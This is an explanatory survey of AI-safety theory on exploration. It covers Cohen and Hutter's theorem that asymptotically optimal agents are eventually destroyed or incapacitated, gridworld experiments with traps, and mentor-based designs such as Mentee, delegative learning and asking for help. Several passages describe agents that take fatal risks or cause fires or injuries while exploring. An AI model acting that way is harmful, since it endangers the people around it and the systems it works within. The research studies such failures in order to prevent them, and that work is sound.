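The probability of destruction has to stay above a fixed level. Suppose the ground became firmer with use, so that the first drive along the edge carried a risk of 1/4, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on. The robot could then drive there forever and have a 1/2 chance of surviving. Destruction would count as inaccessible in that warehouse, although every drive is risky.

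Cohen and Hutter don't specify which histories count as destruction, because the theorem holds for any event. For sceptics, they suggest treating the reader's brain as a probability distribution over answers. The event is then the set of all histories in which, at some point, that brain would answer yes with a probability above 0.9 if asked whether the agent seemed destroyed. This defines the set exactly, although nobody could write it down.

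### The assumption that there is no heaven

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which Cohen and Hutter call the No Heaven Assumption. An agent that already gets the maximum reward forever has nothing better to find, so it doesn't need to explore to meet its guarantee.

The assumption is weaker than it sounds. It allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for nearly all of its effective horizon. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 on nine of every ten steps and 0 on the tenth satisfies the assumption. With a discount of 0.99, the agent's value there never rises above about 0.904.

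### Why the agent tries everything

The main step of the proof is the Try Everything Lemma. For any computable deterministic policy, any recognisable context that recurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow that policy from that context for m steps in a row.

The proof is by contradiction. It begins with a single step, here the robot's first step along the edge.

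1. Suppose the robot has taken this step exactly 20 times and never takes it again, although it keeps returning to the ledge.
2. A second environment matches the true one in everything that has happened so far, but in it the 21st such step leads to heaven. This environment is computable, because a program for it only needs to simulate the true environment and count steps.
3. The robot never takes the 21st step, so the two environments look the same to it for ever. The true environment has no heaven, so the robot's value stays some distance below 1 in both.
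4. In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 whenever the robot stands at the ledge. The gap between this and the robot's own value therefore reappears at every visit and doesn't shrink to zero.

The robot thus fails the strong standard in the second environment. The guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, so the robot can't stop after 20 steps or, by the same argument, after any other number of steps.

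Longer behaviours need an extra argument. With a discount of 0.9, a heaven that starts after ten steps without reward is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A robot that can get 0.5 by staying away from the edge would lose nothing by not starting. The proof therefore builds up the behaviour one step at a time. The robot takes the first step infinitely often, and each time, a single further step might lead straight to heaven. So it must also take the second step infinitely often, and so on up to the tenth.

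An agent can't avoid this by letting its probability of random exploration fall quickly. If it tries something with probability 1/t at every step t, the expected number of tries grows without limit. With probability 1/t², the expected number of tries after step 100 is about 0.01, so the agent will almost certainly never try it again, which the lemma rules out. A strongly optimal agent also has to keep pressing the button from the previous section at steps whose number is a power of two, even though these come further and further apart, because a program can recognise them.

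The proof doesn't depend on how likely the heaven is. An agent still has to take the 21st step even if it gives the heaven a chance of one in a billion, or considers a fatal fall far more likely. AIXI would compare the two chances and stay away from the edge. Even a robot that has learned to drive along the edge without falling has to keep trying the clumsy ways of doing it, because the lemma covers every computable policy.

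Cohen and Hutter write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump to find out.

### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and Hutter's theorem for strongly optimal agents follows quickly. If the true environment has no heaven, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

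Suppose an event stays accessible. By the lemma, the agent follows the policy that can cause it, from the right context and for the required number of steps, infinitely often. Each try brings the event about with probability at least ε, so

probability that the event has not happened after n tries ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

which tends to zero as n grows. If each drive along the edge carries a 1% risk, the robot's chance of survival is about 50% after 69 drives and about 1% after 460. At a risk of one in a million, it falls to 1% after about 4.6 million drives. Making the manoeuvre safer postpones the robot's destruction but doesn't prevent it unless the risk disappears or dwindles towards zero.

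In some worlds, every agent is eventually destroyed, for instance by a meteorite that has a fixed probability of striking at every step, whatever the agent does. The theorem is true but uninformative in such worlds. It matters in worlds where a careful agent could survive forever, such as the warehouse, where the robot only has to keep away from the edge.

The event could also be something other than the agent's own destruction, such as a fire in the warehouse or an injury to a worker. An asymptotically optimal robot will cause these too, unless they become inaccessible first, for example because the robot has been destroyed. The theorem also covers welcome events, such as the robot finding a shorter route.

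### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average over time, so it can ignore opportunities that become increasingly rare. The weaker theorem therefore concerns contexts that occur regularly, meaning that their share of steps doesn't fall to zero in the long run. If there is no heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

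Suppose the robot reaches the ledge once every thousand steps, and each time it refuses to drive along the edge, it falls short of the best attainable value by 0.1. Its average gap would then stay at 0.0001 or more, so a weakly optimal robot has to keep driving there. If it reached the ledge only at steps that are powers of two, the average gap would tend to zero, and a weakly optimal robot could stay away. A strongly optimal robot would have to take the risk in both cases.

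### What "incapacitated" covers

Cohen and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. In a typical case, a robot has damaged its wheels and can no longer reach a ledge that would destroy it. The robot hasn't been destroyed, but it can't do much.

But the definition covers more than this, and "incapacitated" sounds worse than the condition it describes. A healthy robot also counts as incapacitated if people have put railings along every ledge, or if it has removed every danger itself. No sequence of moves can destroy a chess program, so it would count as incapacitated from the start, although it plays well. More literally, the theorem establishes that the agent either dies or ends up with no lasting opportunity to cause its own death.

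This second outcome requires that no computable course of action, however foolish, carries a fixed chance of destruction whenever some recognisable situation recurs. An agent that can use tools, move about and alter its surroundings in the physical world could hardly meet this condition without losing much of what makes it capable. "Destroyed or incapacitated" is therefore a fair description of a robot operating freely in the world, but not of software whose only actions are harmless.

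### How long destruction takes

The theorem sets no time limit. "Infinitely often" allows the tries to be arbitrarily far apart, provided they never stop. Suppose the robot could drive along the edge at any time and did so with probability 1/t at step t. It would make about 14 drives in its first million steps and have about an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival would fall to 1% only after roughly 10²⁰⁰ steps. With a discount of 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps ahead carry little weight, so a death that far off makes practically no difference to the robot's value today.

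The theorem sets no time limit on when the agent is destroyed or incapacitated, which makes it less useful for predicting what will happen to any particular machine. This doesn't make asymptotic optimality more attractive, because that guarantee has no time limit either. A robot that very rarely drives along the edge will also be very slow to discover any benefit of doing so.

An exploring agent can be destroyed quickly where traps are common. For the revised paper, Cohen, Hutter and Catt tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid. Each tile was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that stepped on a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The discount and planning depth were the same as in the earlier maze experiments, and the published results average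 20 runs. All three agents explored until they fell into traps.

Each agent initially considered a tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It therefore believed that stepping onto an unknown tile was as likely to trap it, with a loss of 30 reward per step for ever, as to reveal a dispenser that gave 0.75 per step. A reward-maximising agent with a long enough horizon would normally decline this gamble. The experiment didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show how much of the damage such an agent would have avoided.

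### If the assumption fails

If the true environment does offer a heaven, the lemma no longer follows from asymptotic optimality alone, because an agent that has reached heaven can stop exploring without losing anything. A designer could in theory exploit this by giving the maximum reward for ordinary safe behaviour. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, in which people decide to give an agent near-maximal reward for ever and build it to recognise that they have done so. They observe that this amounts to freezing the agent's policy. Exploration would no longer endanger the agent, but it would have no reason to improve.

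Even this exception doesn't help the known agents. Cohen and Hutter say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, whether or not a heaven is within reach. BayesExp and Inq do so because they explore according to the information they expect to gain, which a high reward doesn't reduce.

The other condition is that the guarantee must cover every computable environment. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this includes worlds whose laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the reader argued, so they can act well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that the best policy for the true environment exists and one could follow it, but that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics. Under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, he argued, one must either forgo some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies with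 it, or destroy oneself.

Cohen's answer applies only to an agent that must be guaranteed to learn. With a short list of candidate environments, the required exploration can be finite. If ten drives along the edge were enough to tell all the candidates apart, the robot would have about a 90% chance of surviving them. If it survived, it would have learned its environment, provided the true one was on the list. So a designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out enough environments beforehand, but the agent's safety then depends on whether the designer was right to rule them out.

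### Why this goes beyond the known results on regret

Theorists already knew that traps rule out a general guarantee of low regret, and that learners with low regret per episode can fall into them. Cohen and Hutter's theorem shows that asymptotic optimality also requires exploration that leads the agent into a trap. Asymptotic optimality had seemed the natural alternative to low regret because it does not penalize an agent for past falls.

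The theorem's conclusion is also stronger. An agent that tosses a coin at the two doors has an even chance of choosing correctly, but the theorem puts the probability of destruction or incapacity at 1 in every environment that meets its conditions. Cohen and Hutter write that others had described traps as a risk, and that they know of no earlier work in which traps are a certainty for agents of a certain calibre. The result also doesn't depend on a finite number of states. If it did, they say, one could hope that better technology would remove the difficulty, as one might hope it will for self-driving car crashes.

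The paper also argues that humanity would destroy itself if it experimented enough to be sure of understanding the universe. Before the first atomic test, a Manhattan Project scientist wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The team correctly calculated that it wouldn't. Nine years later, another nuclear test was more than twice as powerful as predicted because the calculations had missed a reaction pathway. The earlier calculations could have contained a similar oversight. This example illustrates the danger of a single experiment, but it doesn't show that humanity's destruction is certain. Humanity isn't committed to asymptotic optimality, and people can leave a question open, as the boy who wanted to fly did.

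### Why not simply prefer a Bayes-optimal agent?

Cohen and Hutter call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, but conclude that artificial agents may need something like parenting. In the same online discussion, a reader asked why they hadn't drawn the more obvious conclusion that designers should aim for Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality.

Cohen replied that the two ideas are compatible, since in the simplest version of parenting the agent is itself Bayes-optimal. Theory provides little information about how much such an agent will explore or learn, because this depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. He accepted that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it strikes the right balance. He saw no reason to do without people who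 can steer the agent towards situations where the trade-off is milder, as long as such people are available.

Cohen and his questioner agree that asymptotic optimality is the wrong aim in a dangerous world, but disagree about whether Bayes-optimality is enough. The results on dogmatic priors support Cohen, because recommending Bayes-optimality without a prior leaves most of the agent's behaviour unspecified. But a parent only helps if the parent knows more about the dangers than the agent does.

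Another participant defended a modest kind of safe exploration. Someone who tries a new food doesn't know whether it will taste good but is confident that it isn't poisonous. Similarly, an agent with a reliable model of its world could explore where it is unsure about the reward but sure that no lasting harm will follow. Such an agent wouldn't be asymptotically optimal, because it would never try some things, and the proposal assumes that the agent has somehow already acquired a reliable model.

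A third asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality but still useful. He found that requiring an agent to do well across a whole distribution of plausible environments soon leads back to maximising expected utility. Cohen had no good general answer and suggested only the guarantee proved in the same paper for Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore for it and eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

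### Later work

Later papers have mostly changed the problem rather than disputing the proof. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) cites the result as a fundamental problem of general environments, because to learn an optimal policy in the limit, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those it can't recover from. It proposes an agent that relies on mentors instead.

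*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes theoretical work on irreversible costs as still limited and asking for help as the most common approach. The paper also reviews two closely related studies that don't use help, but their results depend on strong assumptions, including that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start and that somebody resets it periodically.

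*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent that can ask for help can obtain high reward in an unknown environment without resets, and become self-sufficient while doing so. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's theorem because the agent works in a Markov decision process, a much narrower setting than all computable environments, and can learn about a danger by asking.

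*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) offers a practical parallel, comparing learning algorithms in simulated environments that vary in how hard mistakes are to reverse. As mistakes became harder to reverse, every method that learned without resets ended up in the irreversible trap more often, including methods designed for safety and those that learn to return to a safe state. The learned recovery policies worked while a deviation was easy to undo, but failed once the force pulling the agent into the trap exceeded what its motors could produce. Learners returned to the start after each episode remained stable. None of these algorithms is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't explain their failures.

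## Mentee, delegation and asking for help: leaving exploration to a mentor

Several designs leave exploration to a mentor (a person or trusted policy) that can choose an action in the agent's place while the agent watches. For example, a robot can learn about a ledge without driving over it if someone who knows the ledge steers. Each design needs a rule for when to ask for help, so that the agent learns about dangers from the mentor but can still become independent.

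Mentee assumes almost nothing about its environment, but its guarantee is weaker than those of delegative reinforcement learning and the asking-for-help algorithms of 2024 and 2025, which assume more.

### When Mentee defers

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their theorem about destruction. At each step, Mentee defers to the mentor with some probability. Otherwise it follows the policy with the highest value under its mixture, as AIXI does.

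Mentee has beliefs about two things: which environment it is in, and which policy the mentor follows. It updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, and its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor has acted. From these it calculates G(m, k), the number of bits it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of watching the mentor. The probability that it defers is

sum over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1 of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m)

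where η is a constant that the designer sets. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, and three quarters of the total belongs to stretches of at most three steps. If Mentee has been expecting a steady gain of one bit per step, it defers with probability η, which is 10% for η = 0.1. At 0.01 bits per step, the probability is 0.1%.

The expected information gain shrinks as experience accumulates. If a bandit arm's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as the agent knows, the first pull is expected to yield about 0.28 bits of information, a pull after five wins and five losses about 0.06, and a pull after fifty of each about 0.007.

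Mentee's rule closely resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan, while Mentee counts only what it would learn by watching the mentor. If the mentor never goes near a certain ledge, deferring reveals nothing about what lies below it. Inq would then have a reason to go and look, but Mentee's rule gives it none.

### Two guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, as does any shortfall in its value relative to the mentor's. The proofs, like the one for Inq, require finite entropy and a bounded horizon. They also require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among Mentee's candidates.

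Deferral fades for the same reason as Inq's exploration, because Mentee has only finitely many bits to gain. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, Mentee's predictions about the results of the mentor's policy must be nearly right. Its predictions about its own policy become right too, as they do for any Bayesian agent. Therefore

true value of Mentee's plan ≈ its estimate of that value ≥ its estimate for the mentor's policy ≈ true value of the mentor's policy

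The inequality holds because Mentee chooses the plan with the highest estimate.

An agent that always defers would match its mentor but never exceed it, and would use up the mentor's time. Mentee can surpass its mentor, since the proof doesn't require the mentor to be skilled. Cohen and colleagues know of no agent with a stronger guarantee across all computable environments, except the asymptotically optimal agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated.

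### A mentor at the two doors

Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is, but that a wrong generalisation could still lead it to take a fatal action while exploiting, when it acts on its own. It also uses the same planning rule as AIXI, so it may accept a 4% chance of losing everything in return for a 5% chance of doubling its reward.

Watching a careful mentor does less to prevent this than one might expect, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. If the mentor passes a ledge a thousand times without driving along its edge, Mentee learns that this mentor avoids the edge but doesn't count that as evidence that the edge is dangerous.

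The two doors show how large the gap can be. Suppose a mentor who knows the way to heaven stands beside Mentee. Mentee considers the two environments equally likely, and the mentor equally likely to go left or right. Deferring once would answer both questions, for a gain of 2 bits. At the first step there are no earlier expectations to include, so only the terms with k = 0 count. With η = 0.1, the formula then gives a deferral probability of about 11%. In the remaining 89% of cases Mentee picks a door itself and is wrong half the time, so it ends up in hell with probability 44%. A larger η raises the deferral probability at the first step, but never above 64%.

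Both theorems hold in this example because they compare Mentee with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current situation, and a mentor who takes over in hell also gets no reward. Closing the gap requires either an agent that is cautious when it acts alone, such as the pessimistic agent, or one that draws conclusions from what the mentor avoids.

### Mentee in the gridworld with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had all explored until they fell into traps. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random, so it was safe but had no strategy for finding reward.

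Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the other three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred on 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage points) of steps. The mentor's random walk took Mentee to places it could not safely have explored alone, and once Mentee knew of a dispenser, it could return there by itself. However, Mentee's probability of deferring declined slowly, and each time the mentor led it away from a dispenser, the approximate planner took a while to bring it back.

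This test is small and rather favourable to Mentee. The published results come from one random seed, though Cohen and colleagues report similar results with several others. As in the earlier maze experiments, the agents planned only 6 steps ahead. Mentee also started with the right kind of hypothesis about its mentor. It assumed that in each cell the mentor chose evenly among some subset of the four directions, which exactly describes a mentor that avoids traps and otherwise moves at random but would not describe a human mentor. The comparison also lacked a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's lead came from the mentor's help and how much from Mentee's more cautious planning rule.

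### Delegation: learning from what the mentor avoids

Kosoy treats the mentor's choices as evidence about danger. An earlier version of her approach hid the reward from the agent and, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, needed a mentor whose most likely action was always optimal. The version with a visible reward requires much less of the mentor. The paper on this version appeared at a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR 2019, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate.

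The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which pairs a Markov decision process with a policy for the mentor. All the processes have the same finite set of states, the same actions and the same rewards, and they differ in where the actions lead. Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane (her own word for mentor is "advisor") if, in every state,

- it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and
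- it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Each hypothesis on the list pairs a mentor with a process, and the mentor must be ε-sane for that process. This lets the agent infer danger from the mentor's behaviour, because any action the mentor might take under a hypothesis is safe under that hypothesis.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check.

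1. Begin with equal belief in all N hypotheses.
2. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and find the best action under it at each step.
3. Take that action only if the mentor would sometimes take it in this state under every hypothesis that still has weight. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update on the result, including what the mentor did, and discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff.

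If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes.

At the two doors, a mentor who never destroys value always goes right in environment A and always goes left in environment B. Suppose the agent draws A and wants to go right. The mentor would never go right in B, so the agent delegates. If the mentor goes right, the agent can immediately rule out B and has lost nothing. With one delegation, the agent learns which environment it is in, which it could otherwise learn only by walking through a door itself.

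Cohen and colleagues say this agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The algorithm is slightly more permissive than this, because what the mentor does in one state can rule out hypotheses about another.

### What delegation costs

Kosoy also measures regret from the start of the agent's life, but in discounted value. For a discount γ sufficiently close to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is at most

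C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant the theorem leaves unspecified. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the effective horizon becomes about 10,000 times as long and the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten. The bound on the number of delegations rises by a factor of ten, so the bound on delegations as a share of the horizon falls by a factor of a thousand. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the regret bound, even without counting the logarithm. A realistic agent would need a very long list of hypotheses, so their number raises the bound more than any other part of the formula.

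As with Mentee, the number of delegations is limited because each one yields information and the agent has a finite amount to learn. With ten equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with 3.3 bits of uncertainty. If ε is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.01, Kosoy's proof guarantees at least 0.00055 bits per delegation, which allows about 6,000 delegations in the worst case, though the two-door example needed only one.

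Without the cutoff, a single far-fetched hypothesis in which an action is deadly could keep the agent asking about that action for a very long time. But the cutoff can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis, after which its safety check may approve a trap. The probability that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most N − 1 times the cutoff, or 9% in this example. A lower cutoff reduces this risk but leads to more delegations.

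The designer must also choose the discount in advance, because the cutoff and the interval length depend on it. A policy with a fixed chance of falling into a trap loses a fixed share of its reward however long it runs, so the agent can achieve lower regret over longer horizons only if the designer gives it a lower cutoff at the start.

In return, the agent comes close to the best possible value in its environment, not just the mentor's value. In a bandit where every arm is safe, a mentor who pulls arms at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of arms. The agent still learns which arm is best, even though copying that mentor would be useless.

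### Catastrophe as a product of risks

Kosoy's agent can handle only finitely many states, and in the physical world an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* removes this limit by replacing explicit hypotheses about the world with a measure of similarity between situations.

In each round the agent sees an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product of the payoffs:

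payoff in round 1 × payoff in round 2 × … × payoff in round T

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% in each of 1,000 rounds, multiplying the chances of avoiding it in each round gives a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The usual standard in learning theory, that the average loss per round approaches zero, is far too lenient here. An agent whose risk per round is 1/√T meets that standard, but over 10,000 rounds its risk is 1% per round, and it is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

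The agent never sees a payoff, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. All its knowledge comes from the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", which lets the agent apply what it learned from one input to another. If the agent takes the mentor's action for input x′ at input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

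### Why asking now and then is not enough

This assumption alone doesn't keep the agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other, so it has to guess in every section where it has never asked for help, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

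Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It can then have asked in at most a tenth of the sections. A wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

e^(−450,000 × 0.000025) = e^(−11.25)

or about 1 in 77,000.

An agent with ten times as many questions could solve this particular problem by spreading them over all the sections, but an adversary can respond by making the sections narrower. Narrower sections also make each wrong action less risky, which limits how far the adversary can go. With as many sections as rounds, even an agent that was wrong every time would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least about 61%. The proof therefore has the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but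 more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Mentors that an agent can learn to predict

The construction depends on a mentor whose behaviour follows no overall pattern, so the agent has to learn what the mentor does in each section separately. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

Their main measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in a class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, the class "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with c unknown, has VC dimension 1. At any single distance, some policies brake and others don't, but given two distances, no policy brakes at the farther one and not at the nearer one. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number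 of sections and grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no small region of inputs can appear much more often than its size would suggest. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the agent needs a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner. The braking rule does not meet this stricter condition, because an adversary can keep choosing distances between the largest at which the mentor is known to brake and the smallest at which it is known not to, and can make the agent's prediction wrong each time.

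The algorithm asks the mentor for help in a small, random fraction of rounds and whenever the situation is unfamiliar. The random questions steadily improve its predictions of the mentor and limit how many mistakes it makes. If the agent intends to brake, for example, it looks for the most similar situation in which it saw the mentor brake, and asks for help if even that one is too different. By local generalization, a mistake in a familiar situation does little harm. Since the mistakes are also few, the total risk is small.

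### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Most tasks require more than avoiding catastrophe, which a surgical robot could do by never operating. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, written with Juan Liévano-Karim, they link four learning problems in a chain to show that it can.

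1. Take any algorithm that predicts the mentor well when it sees the mentor's action every time. Let it see that action only in randomly chosen rounds. It will make more mistakes, by a factor the theorem specifies.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
3. Put that algorithm, unchanged, into a Markov decision process. Its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

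The last step works because the payoff can represent the probability of reaching any one group of states instead of another. An algorithm that is simultaneously safe for all such payoffs reaches nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities. If the total regret in the catastrophe problem is 0.03, the agent loses about 3% of the maximum reward per step compared with the mentor. The theorem compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so the comparison includes all the reward lost after an early fall into a trap.

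Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks, its average loss of reward per step and its regret in the catastrophe problem all shrink as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
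| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The 2024 algorithm has regret of order T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and asks for help on a fraction of steps of order T^(−1/(4n + 2)). With n = 1 and a million steps, these are 1% and 10%, so it is safer than the later algorithm but asks more often.

Learning slows down because the agent needs known examples close to every point. To have one within about 0.01 of each point, it needs on the order of a hundred examples along a line of length 1, ten thousand in a square and a million in a cube. The regret bounds also include a factor of at least ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With that many steps, n = 2 and every other constant set to 1, the bound on the risk of catastrophe exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect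 that starting with a set of recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, so it must always recognise an unfamiliar situation. Researchers have no method that does this reliably. An agent that mistakes a new danger for a familiar scene won't ask for help, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### What each design asks of its mentor

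| Design | Environments covered | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Every computable environment | Its policy is among the agent's candidates | At least the mentor's value, from wherever the agent now stands |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of finite Markov decision processes | Never destroys long-term value and is sometimes optimal | Nearly the best possible value, measured from the start |
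| Asking when unfamiliar (2025) | Markov decision processes with infinitely many states | Its policy comes from a learnable class and carries over to similar states | Nearly the mentor's reward, measured from the start |

Mentee's theorems and those of Plaut and colleagues still hold when the mentor is reckless, but they then guarantee only that the agent does about as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, an agent with a regret of 0.03 has at least a 96% chance. If the mentor's chance is 50%, the agent's may be as low as 47%.

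Kosoy's theorem requires a safe mentor, and its definition of safety is stricter than the everyday one. Suppose a building has a gas leak with a 1% chance of exploding at each step until somebody closes the valve. Every step of delay destroys 1% of the long-term value. A mentor who opens a window before closing the valve is therefore not ε-sane, even though most people would call that cautious.

None of the three designs requires a mentor who can explain or foresee danger. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage over having people block risky actions during training. They agree that blocking is better if people can recognise each risky action in time, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But in a complex environment, a mentor may never carry out some deadly sequence of actions simply because it is long and unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as deadly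 if the agent began it.

### If no safe mentor is available

All of this assumes that somebody already knows how to act safely. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They say the mentor could also be an existing artificial agent that people trust to be safe but that isn't very good at the task. Neither suggestion helps with a task that nobody has yet done safely. A person asked about a new kind of experiment may be guessing, and the agent would take the guess as evidence that the action is safe.

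Plaut, Zhu and Russell answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. This is consistent with the two-doors example, where an agent without prior knowledge can't do better than chance. But their recommendation is for the people who deploy an agent, and it doesn't help an agent already at work when its mentor becomes unavailable.

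The mentor also has to be available at the right moment, because in all three models it acts within the same step in which the agent asks. A robot that notices halfway through a fall that its situation is unfamiliar gains nothing by asking. The mentor can't plan to stop on a set date either. Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero, but the theorem doesn't limit the total number of deferrals, and an agent that asks in unfamiliar situations may need help whenever it meets one.

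Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who for some years keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the end of those years, the child should know which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. The comparison suggests that an agent could ask for much of its help early, in places where mistakes do little lasting harm. It would then rely on its own judgement about what to leave alone, but nobody has proved that this judgement would be good enough.

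Learning without a mentor remains difficult. One of the methods that failed in *REVERSAL-BENCH* had a mechanism for undoing its moves. Plaut and colleagues accept that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest that an agent could learn caution from bad but not catastrophic experiences. For example, a person who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model can't yet represent this kind of learning, because its agent learns only from the mentor.

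## The pessimistic agent: avoiding what has never happened before

A mentor is only useful if the agent asks before it does something fatal. Mentee may not ask, because it plans like AIXI when it acts alone. At the two doors, it can walk into hell even though a knowledgeable mentor is available. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changes the planning rule so that the agent judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible, and asks a mentor when every plan looks worthless.

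The pessimistic agent is meant to protect against dangers that nobody has listed. A designer can't forbid every bad outcome in a complex environment because nobody can list them all. The agent is instead wary of anything that has never happened before.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

The agent plans in four steps.

1. Rank all candidate environments by their current weight.
2. Go down the ranking and keep environments until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
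3. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of the kept environments. This is its pessimistic value.
4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent gives a weight of 70% to an environment in which an untested action brings a reward of 1 forever, 25% to one in which it wastes one step but does no lasting harm, and 5% to one in which it leads to hell. AIXI would value the untested action at about 0.82 and try it. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β.

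| β | Environments kept | Pessimistic value of trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Lasting reward | 1 | Try |
| 0.9 | Lasting reward, harmless failure | 0.495 | Stay safe |
| 0.96 | All three | 0 | Stay safe |

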